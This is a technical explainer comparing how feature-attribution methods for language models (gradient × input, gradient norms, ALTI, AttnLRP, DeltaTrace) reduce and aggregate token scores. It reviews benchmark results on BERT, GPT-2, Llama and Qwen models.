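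Gradient × input did worse in only one combination, token in context on the long reviews, where its precision was 0.35 against 0.50. The lower-ranked of the two planted tokens came 212th on average, compared with 161st in a random ranking. The random results imply that these reviews had about 240 tokens, so one planted token usually came near the bottom. A token whose dimension scores cancel gets a total near zero, which should put it in the middle of the ranking if other tokens have negative totals. A place near the bottom suggests a clearly negative total instead, so the method seems to have detected the token but scored it as evidence against the prediction.

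The average gradient appeared to do better than the size of the gradient in one case, the LSTM on the toxic comments. Its precision there was higher for single tokens (0.59 against 0.37) and for ordered pairs (0.60 against 0.56). But under all three rules, ranking by the size of the gradient placed all the planted tokens within a smaller top portion of the list. For single tokens, their average position was second in that ranking and sixth in the ranking by average gradient.

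The methods ranked in the opposite order on BERT, where the size of the gradient found nearly every planted token and gradient × input missed about half. LIME, which masks random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs, also gives signed scores but has no dimensions to sum. With 3,000 masked versions of each text, it found at least 98% of the single tokens on BERT, so signed scores weren't the problem in themselves. It did less well on the rules with two tokens. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy than an LSTM's. That could explain why the size of the gradient worked so well, but not why gradient × input did so poorly. All the results come from one trained model for each combination.

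### A ranking made of rounding errors

BERT's normalisation is a more likely explanation for the average gradient's results. Bastings and colleagues don't propose this explanation; it is an inference from their published figures. As derived earlier, the LayerNorm at BERT's input makes the components of each token's gradient add up to exactly zero. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the computed sum will be a tiny number instead of zero, and the average gradient would then rank tokens by rounding error.

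Comparing two versions of the method tests this idea. Bastings and colleagues explained both the logit f and the probability p that the model computes from it. For their two-class models, the two gradients are related by

gradient of p = p(1 − p) · gradient of f

The factor p(1 − p) is positive and the same for every token in a text, so it changes the size of the scores but not their order. The logit and probability versions should therefore rank tokens identically. They did for the average gradient on the LSTM, and for gradient size and gradient × input on BERT. The rankings differed for the average gradient on BERT. For token in context on the long reviews, its precision was 0.38 with logits and 0.34 with probabilities. For single tokens in the comments, the average rank was 48 with logits and 43 with probabilities. Rounding errors would change the ranking this way, because multiplying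 by the factor changes how the numbers round, whereas a real quantity would keep its ranking.

Rounding errors can also explain the precision of about 0.4, which is far better than chance. They grow with the numbers being added, and a planted token has the largest gradient in nearly every text, so it tends to have the largest rounding error too. The sign of that error is random, and the token ranks first if the error is positive and last if it is negative. A single planted token should therefore come first up to half the time, while its average rank stays near the middle of the text.

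With two planted tokens, both would rank at the top only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, finding both would mean searching almost the whole ranking, so the average search would cover about three quarters of the text, or 1.5 times the depth for a single token. In a truly random ranking, finding both would take two thirds of the text on average, or 1.33 times the depth for a single token. The observed ratios on BERT were 1.54 and 1.56 for the long reviews, and 1.46 and 1.50 for the comments. The ratio for the short reviews was 1.75, but it is less reliable because the ranks there are small whole numbers.

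We therefore can't learn anything about cancellation between real pieces of evidence from the average gradient's failure on BERT. Taking the absolute values of these errors would probably have made the method look good, because the errors are larger where the gradient is larger.

Gradient × input measures something different, but normalisation can also force its sum to zero if the program multiplies the gradient by the entire vector that enters LayerNorm. Bastings and colleagues don't say where in BERT they took the gradients, but their integrated-gradients results strongly hint at the location. If the path from the zero baseline to the input scales everything that LayerNorm receives, the output stays the same along the whole path. Integrated gradients should then rank tokens exactly as gradient × input does, and explaining probabilities should give the same ranking as explaining logits.

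Both predictions hold for precision on BERT in all nine combinations, but neither holds on the LSTM, which doesn't normalise its input. On the LSTM, switching from logits to probabilities lowered the precision of integrated gradients from 0.99 to 0.78 for single tokens in long reviews. So the gradient × input scores on BERT were probably also remnants of sums that normalisation had forced to zero. The rankings from these scores don't change between logits and probabilities, so the remnants must come mostly from something both calculations share, such as rounding in the forward pass. This would also explain why the mask baseline improved the results, because subtracting another token's embedding gives a sum that needn't be zero.

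The results on BERT are still a good reason not to use these signed scores with that model. Bastings and colleagues recommend the L2 norm of the gradient for checking whether a simple combination of tokens determines BERT's output. They point to a study by Pouya Pezeshkpour and colleagues that used signed averages to look for single planted tokens in short film reviews and found them only 12% to 13% of the time. Pezeshkpour's team had cited Atanasova and colleagues in support of averaging, but the two scores share only a name, because the one that did well in the earlier study was almost certainly an average of absolute values.

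In the 2025 test on verb forms described earlier, the size of the gradient also did better on BERT and GPT-2 small, but not on Llama 3.2 1B.

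## What is lost when the sign is dropped?

On BERT, the length of the gradient found nearly every planted token, while signed sums missed about half. But an unsigned score doesn't show whether a token supports or opposes the output, and adding up unsigned token scores over words, sentences or whole answers usually doesn't give a meaningful total.

### Seven reductions of the same numbers

In the linear "dreadful film" classifier, the products of gradient and embedding were 1, 1 and 1 for "dreadful" and 2, −1.5 and −1 for "film", and the negative logit was 2.5. The table reduces each token's three products to one score in six ways, and to a pair of totals in the last row. "Survives rotation" means the score stays the same when the embedding axes rotate and the model's outputs don't change.

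| Reduction | "dreadful" | "film" | Keeps direction | Adds up to the output | Survives rotation | Can be added over words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 3 | −0.5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean of the products | 1 | −0.17 | yes | after multiplying by d | yes | yes |
| Absolute sum | 3 | 4.5 | no | no | no | as an upper limit |
| L2 norm of the gradient | 2.45 | 3.74 | no | no | yes | only as squares |
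| L2 norm of the products | 1.73 | 2.69 | no | no | no | only as squares |
| Positive products only | 3 | 2 | support only | no | no | as an upper limit |
| Positive and negative totals | +3, 0 | +2, −2.5 | yes | yes, combined | only their sum | yes |

"Film" lowers the logit by 0.5, yet the absolute sum and both norms rank it above "dreadful".

The signed sums total 2.5 here because the model is linear. In a deep network, their total matches the output only if the attribution method conserves it, and no reduction can recover a total that a normalisation layer has forced to zero. Norms are not additive even in the linear case. The gradient for both words together has a length of √(2.45² + 3.74²) = 4.47, while the two separate lengths sum to 6.19.

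Reporting positive and negative totals side by side looks like the most complete option, but it contains no more information than the signed sum S and the absolute sum A:

positive total = (A + S) / 2

size of the negative total = (A − S) / 2

For "film" these are 2 and 2.5. The two totals therefore depend on the choice of axes, as A does. They also tend to be almost equal in a real model. With 768 dimensions, S is about 4% of A by chance alone, so the positive products of a typical token make up between 48% and 52% of its absolute sum. Ranking tokens by their positive products is therefore close to ranking them by absolute sum, and a token that opposes the output can rank nearly as high as one that supports it. Discarding negative values after the sum gives 3 for "dreadful" and 0 for "film". Rotating the axes doesn't change these scores, but the 0 makes "film" look like a word with no effect.

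### Large vectors that offset each other

In an example from the Learning Interpretability Tool's tutorial, a small sentiment classifier labels "a sometimes tedious film" as negative. Replacing "tedious" with "exciting" changes the label to positive with very high confidence. The signed scores change substantially, but the gradient's norm, or length, hardly changes. Both words may well be equally influential, so the norm isn't wrong, but a reader who sees only the norm can't tell that the evidence now supports the positive label instead of the negative one.

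However, a sign helps only if it is correct. In one example from the same tutorial, gradient × input gave the opposite signs to the other methods, and the tutorial advises against relying on it for this classifier. A wrong sign is more misleading than no sign, which is the best argument for using norms on models where signed sums have failed.

Norms have another weakness when several tokens contribute to the same vector. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, examine a measure that Kobayashi and colleagues had proposed for the attention part of a layer. With the attention weights and the norm held at their actual values, the output y at one position is a sum of vectors, one from each token, plus a constant. Kobayashi and colleagues take the length of a token's vector T as its contribution:

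contribution = |T|

Ferrando and colleagues object that this ignores where the vector points. They also note that outlier dimensions can dominate a length, because the formula squares every component. Their own method, ALTI, measures how close each vector lies to the output. It uses the L1 distance, which avoids the squaring:

closeness = |y|₁ − |y − T|₁, or 0 if this is negative

Each token's share is its closeness divided by the total closeness of all tokens. For example, if three tokens contribute the vectors (4, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 2), the output without the constant is (1, 2), which has an L1 length of 3.

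| Vector | Length | L1 distance from the output | ALTI's share | Signed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | 5 | 0% | 80% |
| (−3, 0) | 3 | 6 | 0% | −60% |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 1 | 100% | 80% |

The two longest vectors account for 78% of the total length, although together they add only (1, 0) to the output. ALTI assigns both of them zero, even though removing only the token behind (4, 0) would change the output to (−3, 2). A vector's length measures how far the output would move without that one token, but adding the lengths doesn't give the combined effect of tokens that offset each other. The last column divides the dot product of T and y by the squared length of y. It shows the opposition between tokens and adds up to 100%, but it is another signed sum.

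ALTI multiplies the tables of shares from successive layers to trace the output back to the input tokens. No logit enters these formulas, so a text gets the same scores whichever class one wants to explain. ALTI still did well in deletion tests, in which Ferrando and colleagues removed up to half of the tokens, highest scores first, and averaged the drop in the predicted class's probability. For BERT on short film reviews, the drop was 0.317 with ALTI, 0.223 with the best gradient method (the L2 norm of integrated gradients) and 0.174 with Globenc, a method based on vector lengths. Globenc also includes a further normalisation layer, so it differs from ALTI in more than its use of length instead of distance. The gradient methods, as their formulas define them, were all unsigned too, so the test can't show whether ALTI would beat a signed sum.

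### Keeping only the support

Rollout, an older method, multiplies the attention weights of successive layers. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf) criticises rollout for mixing positive and negative contributions, which can give a token a high score when its contributions should have cancelled. The paper's own method discards the negative contributions.

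Chefer and colleagues start with a relevance of 1 for the class to explain and pass it backward with LRP's positive-only rule. In the residual stream's additions, large numbers of opposite sign can nearly cancel, and the basic rule would then produce enormous shares. They therefore rescale the relevance of the two inputs to each addition so that it still adds up to the whole and neither input's total is negative. At each attention layer, they multiply the relevance of every attention weight by that weight's gradient, keep the positive results and average them over the layer's attention heads. Multiplying the resulting tables across layers gives the token scores, none of which can be negative.

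Scores without a sign can't show evidence against a class, which matters most when a model gets something wrong. In an example from the *Quickstart* guide to LXT, the AttnLRP library, a BERT grammar classifier wrongly labels a sentence containing "they has lots of parameters" as acceptable. The signed AttnLRP score of "has" is negative for the class "acceptable", so someone debugging the model can conclude that the error counted against that class, but too little to change the prediction. A positive-only map would leave "has" blank, as if the error had no effect, and a norm might highlight it as if it were a reason for accepting the sentence.

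Running a positive-only method again for the class "unacceptable" may recover the missing evidence, but the two maps don't share a scale. Relevance starts at 1 for either class, whatever the logits are, so subtracting one map from the other doesn't give a net effect. The text benchmark that Chefer and colleagues used doesn't penalize leaving out the opposing evidence, because it measures how well a method finds the passages that people marked as leading to the decision.

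There are practical reasons to keep only positive values. Bakish and colleagues' position-aware scores got worse without positive-only sums, and some negative scores are not counter-evidence that a reader can use. LXT's *Latent Feature Attribution* traces relevance through Llama 3.1 8B as it completes "I have 5 cats and 3 dogs. My cats love to play with my" with "dogs". In the later layers, the beginning-of-text marker has negative relevance. The documentation suggests that the model may use this position as a scratch pad. The marker has no content related to dogs, so its negative score reflects the model's internal workings rather than evidence in the text.

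### From word pieces to whole answers

Readers usually want scores for whole words. Adding the signed scores of a word's pieces estimates the effect of setting all their vectors to zero together, and it leaves the total score unchanged. Some tools instead average the pieces' scores or keep only the one with the largest absolute value. The next table applies these options to three invented words.

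| Scores of the pieces | Sum | Mean | Largest in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5, −2.4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.5 |

A different word scores highest in each column. The mean penalises a word for being split by the tokenizer, and the largest score hides that the scores of the third word's pieces nearly cancel. Methods that score whole words avoid the choice of how to combine token scores. In the Learning Interpretability Tool, LIME splits the text at spaces and punctuation, so its scores often can't be compared with the token scores of gradient methods.

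For long prompts, even word scores are too many to read. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (2024) presents a tool that can also group token scores by sentence or paragraph. Summing unsigned scores at this level favors long passages, since thirty filler tokens with a score of 0.1 each add up to as much as one decisive token with a score of 3. Averaging has the opposite problem, because one decisive token among thirty filler tokens raises the average only from 0.1 to about 0.2.

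Signed scores can cancel between words. Suppose one review sentence praises the acting (+3), condemns the plot (−2.8) and contains a filler word (+0.1), while another consists of three filler words that score +0.1 each. Both sentences total +0.3. Reporting the positive and negative totals separately distinguishes them, giving +3.1 and −2.8 for the first and +0.3 and 0 for the second. Unlike the same split inside a token, this one has a clear meaning, because each total adds up the scores of words the reader can see, and rotating the embedding axes doesn't change it.

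A model generates an answer by predicting one token at a time, so the scores form a table with a row for each output token and a column for each input token. Captum's code for language models computes each row from the log probability of one output token and adds the rows to score the whole answer. This is mathematically sound because the log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. But an input token that scores 2 for one output token and -2 for another gets a score of 0 for the answer, although it affected both. The code also returns the full table, which shows both effects.

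The code also discards the scores of earlier output tokens. If the answer is "New York", much of the evidence for "York" comes from "New", which isn't part of the prompt. Without that share, the prompt's scores may not add up to the change in the answer's log probability, even with integrated gradients.

In Interpreto, a library for explaining Hugging Face models, the user selects an output token and sees the scores for that token alone (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, *Interpreto*, 2025). Because the display doesn't combine the rows, it avoids cancellation between outputs, but it gives the reader no score for the answer as a whole.

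### Why this word and not that one?

A prompt often contains evidence that raises many logits at once. After "The reviews of the film", the grammar calls for a verb, which favours both "were" and "was". Contrastive attribution removes such shared evidence by explaining the difference between two logits. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, introduced it for language models, to explain why a model predicts a target instead of a particular alternative, the foil. With gradient × input, the contrastive score is

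e · (g_target − g_foil) = e · g_target − e · g_foil

so it equals the difference between two ordinary signed sums. The numbers below are made up and leave out the two articles.

| | For "were" | For "was" | For "were" instead of "was" |
|---|---|---|---|
| reviews | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| of | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| film | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The word "film" raises the logit for "were", but it raises the logit for the singular form more. Explaining the logit for "were" alone would make "film" look like evidence for the plural, while contrasting the two logits reverses its sign. The zero for "of" correctly shows that the word doesn't help to choose between the two forms, though it may still be part of why the model expects a verb at all.

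Norms can be contrastive too, but only if one subtracts the gradients before taking the norm. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives this formula with an L1 norm. If a token's gradients for the two logits are (5, 1) and (5, −1), each has an L1 norm of 6, so subtracting the norms gives 0. Subtracting the gradients first gives (0, 2), which has a norm of 2 and correctly shows that the token can affect the choice between the two outputs.

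The same reasoning applies to classifiers. The sentiment model's 99.95% probability for "I hate this so much!" depends only on the gap of 7.52 between its two logits, 4.17 and −3.35. Attributing only the 4.17 logit leaves out each word's effect on the other one.

Adding the same number to every logit changes no probability, so the sign of a single logit has no meaning on its own. LXT's documentation warns that GPT-2's logits are mostly negative, and that a heatmap can come out with its signs reversed, especially for short prompts. Scores that must add up to a negative logit are negative on balance, even when that logit belongs to the most probable word. The documentation suggests explaining the chosen logit minus roughly the average of all the others, though it says no benchmark has yet tested this. It describes this as equivalent to explaining the softmax output, which is not quite right,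 because the gradient of a log probability subtracts each of the other logits in proportion to its probability, whereas the average gives improbable words the same weight as probable ones.

The choice of foil shapes the explanation as much as the choice of baseline does, and some foils are hard to compare with the original output. Inseq, a toolkit for models that generate text, compares the Italian translations "il manager" and "la manager" to find out what made a model produce the masculine article. The two versions differ in one token, so the comparison is simple. But a tokenizer might split "helpless" into two tokens and "helpful" into three, and then it isn't clear which predictions to compare. The documentation calls this an open research question.

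### What the tools do, and what a report should state

Anyone who runs a tool with its default settings is choosing a reduction, perhaps without knowing it. The table compares the defaults and standard examples in the documentation of six tools, including ferret, a library for explaining text classifiers.

| Tool | Reduction over dimensions | Grouping or rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Captum, text tutorial | signed sum | divides by the L2 norm of all token scores |
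| Captum, generated text | signed sum | adds up over output tokens |
| Inseq, gradient methods | L2 norm | scores for each output token sum to 1 |
| Learning Interpretability Tool, gradient norm | L2 norm | 0 to 1, in purple |
| Learning Interpretability Tool, other methods | signed | −1 to 1, from red or pink to green |
| ferret, gradient × input and integrated gradients | signed sum | none |
| ferret, plain gradient | absolute sum | none |
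| Interpreto's *Saliency* | not fully specified | averages the pieces of each word |
| LXT | signed sum | divides by the largest absolute score |

The names of methods can mislead. For the plain gradient, ferret computes an L1 norm, although its code appears to take a signed sum in every case, because it calls Captum's saliency function with its default absolute values. Interpreto's "Saliency" multiplies the gradient by the embedding unless the user turns this off, so it isn't saliency in the usual sense. Its documentation says only that the method reduces each vector to one number, "e.g., via norm", which leaves open whether the sign survives. Even "mean" is ambiguous, because Ferrando and colleagues' formula for the mean of gradient × input takes absolute values first, whereas the average in Atanasova and colleagues' study almost certainly kept the signs. Ferrando and colleagues' mean scored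 about the same as the L2 norm in their tests (0.207 against 0.199 for BERT on short reviews), while Atanasova and colleagues' average did far worse than the norm.

Defaults also differ above the token level. Inseq's *aggregation functions* (2023) merge word pieces by keeping the score with the largest absolute value, along with its sign if it has one. By default, Inseq explains a probability, Captum's language-model code explains a log probability, and Interpreto explains a logit. Poché and colleagues prefer logits because softmax makes the score for one class depend on all the others. But that dependence is useful for explaining why the model preferred one class to another.

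Rescaling makes heatmaps easier to read but removes information about size. Once a program has divided the scores by the largest one, a text in which nothing mattered can look as vivid as one with decisive evidence. Inseq's rescaling similarly gives every output token a total of 1, however much or little it depended on the input. The value used to start the backward pass can also matter. One of LXT's examples starts with 1, while its example about cats and dogs starts with the logit itself, which multiplies every score by that logit. Rescaling removes this difference if the logit is positive, but if it is negative, starting with the logit would reverse every colour on the map.

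Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that publish attributions. It includes the exact number explained, such as a logit, a probability or a loss, the unit that receives a score, the baseline, and whether the scores are signed, absolute, clipped or rescaled. For text models, a report also needs to state how the program reduced the embedding dimensions, how it combined word pieces and output tokens, and whether it discarded negative values before or after adding. If the model adds position vectors to its embeddings, the report should say which part received the score. An adequate description can be short:

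> The scores are gradient × input for the negative logit minus the positive logit, with norms and attention weights held constant. The input is the word embeddings only, and the baseline is zero. Each word's score is the signed sum over 768 dimensions, added across its word pieces. Marker tokens are left out. The scores shown add up to 6.9 of a difference of 7.5. Colours show each score divided by the largest absolute score, 2.4.

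A reader can use the 2.4 to convert the colours back into logits. The gap between 6.9 and 7.5 is the part of the difference that the coloured words don't explain.

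## How well do these methods work on current language models?

A chatbot writes hundreds or thousands of tokens, many of them reasoning that leads up to the answer, rather than giving one output as a classifier does. Explaining a response therefore requires choosing which of its tokens to explain, as well as how to score the prompt. In studies from 2025 and 2026, signed sums often did best in this setting, though rarely with plain gradient × input. The methods need access to a model's internals, so the tests cover open models, mostly with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

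### When the model reasons before it answers

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, asked Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to find several items scattered through a long text. They used AttnLRP to explain its final answer. When the model answered directly, the top-scoring tenth of the prompt contained 26% of the tokens needed for the answer. When it reasoned first, the figure fell below 10%. Most of the attribution went to the reasoning tokens, whose share rose from about 80% to over 90% as the reasoning got longer.

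The answer depends directly on the reasoning, so AttnLRP isn't wrong here, but the user usually wants to know which part of the prompt led to that reasoning.

FlashTrace, Pan and colleagues' method, traces the attribution back in steps. It first uses ALTI's measure of closeness to score how much tokens contribute to the answer. It then repeats this for the reasoning tokens, weighting each by the score it has just received. Suppose a prompt token gets 0.02 directly and the reasoning gets 0.8 in total. If the prompt token then gets 0.3 of the credit for the reasoning, its final score is 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.26.

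To save time, FlashTrace adds up the vectors of all the tokens it is explaining and measures closeness to the sum. It explained 5,000 tokens in less than 20 seconds, while the fastest alternative took over 38 minutes. The shortcut reduces accuracy somewhat. In a deletion test on multi-step questions, where lower scores are better, FlashTrace scored 0.128, compared with 0.116 for tracing every token separately. FlashTrace's scores, like ALTI's, are never negative.

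*Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* uses integrated gradients to measure how much each segment of a model's reasoning influences the answer. It reports the strength of the attribution separately from the consistency of its direction.

### Slopes between two runs

DeltaTrace explains the reasoning and the answer together. It compares two runs on the same response, one with the original prompt and one with end-of-sequence markers replacing the tokens to be explained. Its signed scores add up to the difference in the response's log probability between the runs. Each response token's probability is conditional on the actual response before it. So if the reasoning copies a number from the prompt and the answer repeats it, masking the number mostly affects the probability of the first copy, in the reasoning. Scoring only the answer would miss much of that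 effect.

Ordinary gradients use the slope at the original input. DeltaTrace instead uses the slope of the line that joins the values from the two runs. For an activation function with input a and output h, where 1 marks the original run and 0 the masked one,

slope = (h₁ − h₀) / (a₁ − a₀)

The gradient was zero in the classifier that capped the evidence from "dreadful" at 2. With the zero vector as the reference, the word's products sum to 3 in the original run and 0 in the masked run, and the cap changes these sums to 2 and 0. The slope between the two runs is therefore 2/3, which reduces each of the three products from 1 to 2/3. They now sum to 2, which is the amount the word adds to the logit.

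When both factors in a product change, DeltaTrace multiplies the change in each factor by the average of the other factor's old and new values. If 2 × 3 becomes 4 × 5, the product rises by 14. The first factor gets 2 × 4 = 8 and the second gets 2 × 3 = 6. When both factors start from zero, each gets half of the product, as in AttnLRP. DeltaTrace's shares can therefore also depend on how a program groups the factors.

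Softmax and normalisation layers have similar rules. One backward pass combines the slopes into a vector m_i for each token, and the token's score is

A_i = (e_i − e_EOS) · m_i

where e_EOS is the embedding of the end marker. This is a signed sum over dimensions.

In the earlier example of a normalised output, f = e₁ / |e| with e = (3, 4), gradient × input gives a signed sum of zero. Suppose the baseline is the end marker, with embedding (4, 3). Then f is 0.8 for the baseline and 0.6 for the original embedding, so the true difference is −0.2. Multiplying the ordinary gradient by the difference between the two embeddings gives −0.224, and DeltaTrace gives −0.2. In this case, most of the improvement over gradient × input comes from the explicit baseline, and the slopes between runs remove the remaining error.

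### Masking the prompt and finding the evidence

*DeltaTrace* uses the deletion test that Pan and colleagues released with FlashTrace. The test replaces prompt tokens with end markers in 20 steps, starting with the highest-scoring tokens, and recalculates the log probability of the response after each step. It then rescales the results so that the original prompt counts as 1 and the fully masked prompt as 0. The RISE score is the area under the resulting curve, so a lower score means the response became improbable sooner.

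The second score, MAS, also measures how closely the sizes of the attributions match the effects of masking. If the masked tokens hold 60% of the positive attribution but the response has lost only 20% of its rescaled score, the remaining shares are 0.4 and 0.8, and the program adds their difference, 0.4, as a penalty at that step. MAS treats negative attributions as zero. For both measures, when the response's score rises, the program replaces it with the lowest value so far, so a method gets no credit if masking an opposing token makes the response more probable.

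On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the lowest RISE score of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks and the lowest MAS score on 11. The table shows RISE for two retrieval tasks and the mathematics problems in the MATH dataset. In the retrieval tasks, the model must look up the numbers that belong to two or eight keys hidden in a long text. The last two columns show how much of the relevant text is in each method's top-scoring tenth of tokens.

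| | RISE, 2 keys | RISE, 8 keys | RISE, MATH | Found, 2 keys | Found, 8 keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate masking | 0.095 | 0.499 | 0.380 | 39% | 1% |
| AttnLRP | 0.196 | 0.377 | 0.368 | 21% | 8% |
| FlashTrace | 0.068 | 0.352 | 0.349 | 46% | 8% |
| DeltaTrace | 0.072 | 0.429 | 0.232 | 67% | 14% |

DeltaTrace has an advantage in the deletion test because the test masks tokens with the same marker that DeltaTrace uses as its baseline, and the fully masked prompt is DeltaTrace's reference run. The search for evidence is a fairer comparison because it involves no masking. DeltaTrace found the most evidence on all six retrieval tasks and on all four tasks where the model had to follow a chain of variable assignments.

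DeltaTrace had the lowest RISE score on every task except those with two, four and eight keys, and it still found more of the evidence on those three. With eight keys, FlashTrace had the best deletion score but found slightly less of the evidence than a random tenth of the tokens would contain, which is about 10%. Perhaps masking other parts of the prompt, such as the wording of the question, can make the response improbable without removing any evidence. DeltaTrace's scores also describe the change from the full prompt to the fully masked one, whereas most of the test's steps use partly masked prompts.

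The results on Qwen3.5-9B, which combines attention with a recurrent memory, were similar. DeltaTrace had a lower RISE score than FlashTrace on 9 of the 13 tasks. It found all the supporting facts for 96% of the questions in a multi-step set, compared with 58% for FlashTrace. It took about as long to run as FlashTrace with one backward step through the reasoning.

These results show that a method can add up positive and negative dimension scores and still find important tokens in a modern model. The paper doesn't compare the signed sum with an unsigned version of the same products, so we can't tell how much the signs helped. DeltaTrace also differs from gradient × input in its baseline, its slopes and the output it explains, and the paper doesn't test these changes one at a time.

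### Which noun does the verb agree with?

For their verb-form test, Arras and colleagues took about 29,000 real sentences, used a grammar parser to find each verb's subject, and explained the difference between the logits for the verb's singular and plural forms. The test doesn't mask anything. Besides the methods compared earlier, the full results include AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit, which splits the logit among the outputs of all the layers and traces the attention part back to the tokens. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

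| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Gradient × input | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| ALTI-Logit | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| CP-LRP | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

AttnLRP and CP-LRP add up signed relevance within each token, and both did far better than gradient × input on all four models. On the Llama models, they also did far better than the gradient norm. So replacing a signed sum with a norm worked well on BERT but isn't a general remedy. Changing the backward rules helped more.

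Following relevance through the softmax improved results on Llama but made them slightly worse on GPT-2. Arras et al. couldn't explain the difference, since the models have mostly similar components. You et al. found that skipping the softmax brought scores closer to leave-one-out on BERT, but the mixed results on Llama and GPT-2 suggest this may not carry over to other models.

The test is weaker evidence of whether the signs are right. One of its measures is based on the assumption that the subject should have a positive score and every other token a zero or negative one. By this standard, AttnLRP scored 33% to 41% of tokens correctly on the four models in the table, compared with 50% for random signs. Arras and colleagues conclude that the assumption is wrong. Other words can also support the correct verb form, so a positive score on them isn't necessarily an error. On Llama 3.2 1B, only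 39% of AttnLRP's positive relevance fell on the subject, though the figure for random scores was 13%.

Labeling errors can distort scores even on a test with a known answer. An earlier version of this benchmark labeled the first subject in each sentence as the correct answer, but in longer sentences that subject often belongs to another verb. After Arras and colleagues corrected the labels, ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small, which measures how high it ranked the subject, rose from about 0.60 to 0.81.

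### Components instead of tokens

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) tested attribution inside four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked attention heads and feed-forward blocks by importance for tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. To test a ranking, they left the highest-ranked components unchanged and replaced the values of the rest with their values on a second prompt that has a different answer. They measured how much of the logit difference between the two answers remained.

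The second prompt serves as an explicit baseline, so gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the difference between a component's values on the two prompts. Arora and colleagues' own method learns the scores by training. Each step picks a random number k, mostly keeps the k highest-scoring components, and adjusts the scores so that the kept components better preserve the original answer. They prove that with plain gradient descent, the first step gives, on average, a weighted form of integrated gradients minus its average over all components. Later steps can correct errors that remain in integrated gradients.

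Their method ranked first on the benchmark's leaderboard, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. This lead is hard to interpret because of the metric, which is the area under a curve showing how much of the logit difference remains as more components are kept. A ranking that preserved the difference exactly at every point would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the selected components produce a much larger difference than the full model does. Large selections also account for most of the area, and a random ranking scores about 0.25.

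Arora and colleagues therefore added a measure called compactness, which counts how often the original answer still beats the alternative and gives more weight to small selections. On this measure, integrated gradients did nearly as well as their method or better, depending on the kind of component ranked.

The weaker gradient methods disagreed with the trained scores about feed-forward blocks but not about attention heads. AttnLRP agreed with the trained scores much more closely, which fits the earlier RelP results for feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large. In both studies, gradient × input could fail even with a sensible baseline. The baseline determines which change the score describes, but the slope also has to be accurate over that whole change.

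### Why the rankings change from test to test

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines a test in which random scores beat nearly every real method. The test keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, replaces the other words' embeddings with zero vectors, and measures how close the model's output stays to the original. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores got 0.132, integrated gradients 0.089 and attention weights 0.052. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, did better, with 0.138.

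The reason is that random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18 and attention weights 17. With more of the text left, the output changed less. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and average the results. The next table shows the corrected results for Llama 3.1 70B, averaged over five datasets. The test keeps high-scoring words in the "keeping" column and removes them in the "removing" column. Higher is better in both.

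| | Keeping | Removing |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.510 | 0.377 |
| Attention weights | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Saliency | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Gradient × input | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 |

Every method beat random scores when the test kept words, but gradient × input and integrated gradients did slightly worse than random when it removed them. Across the experiments, methods generally beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than half of the words. These results probably don't apply to signed sums, because Huang and Chan ran the gradient methods with Inseq's default settings, which reduce each token's dimensions to an L2 norm.

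Deletion tests have another problem, even when they compare equal amounts of text. A prompt with half its words replaced by zero vectors or end markers is unlike anything the model saw in training. The output then changes partly because information is missing and partly because the input is strange, and the test can't separate these effects. To make the inputs less artificial, some tests replace words at random in proportion to their scores instead of deleting a fixed block of top-ranked words. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered embeddings may still differ from natural text.

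The results also depend on how the model processes the altered text. Normally, it recomputes its attention weights and may rely on words it had ignored before. Huang and Chan also ran the test with the attention weights fixed at their original values, so only the content of the removed words could change the output. On Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, Grad-ELLM had the best average score for removing words when the model could recompute its attention, but no method was clearly best when attention was fixed.

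Each test also has its own baseline. Huang and Chan use zero vectors, Pan and colleagues use end markers, and Arora and colleagues use a second prompt. A method that measures contributions against one of these baselines estimates the effect that the test with the same baseline produces, including the model's reaction to the strange input. It may do less well in the other tests even if it estimates that effect just as accurately.

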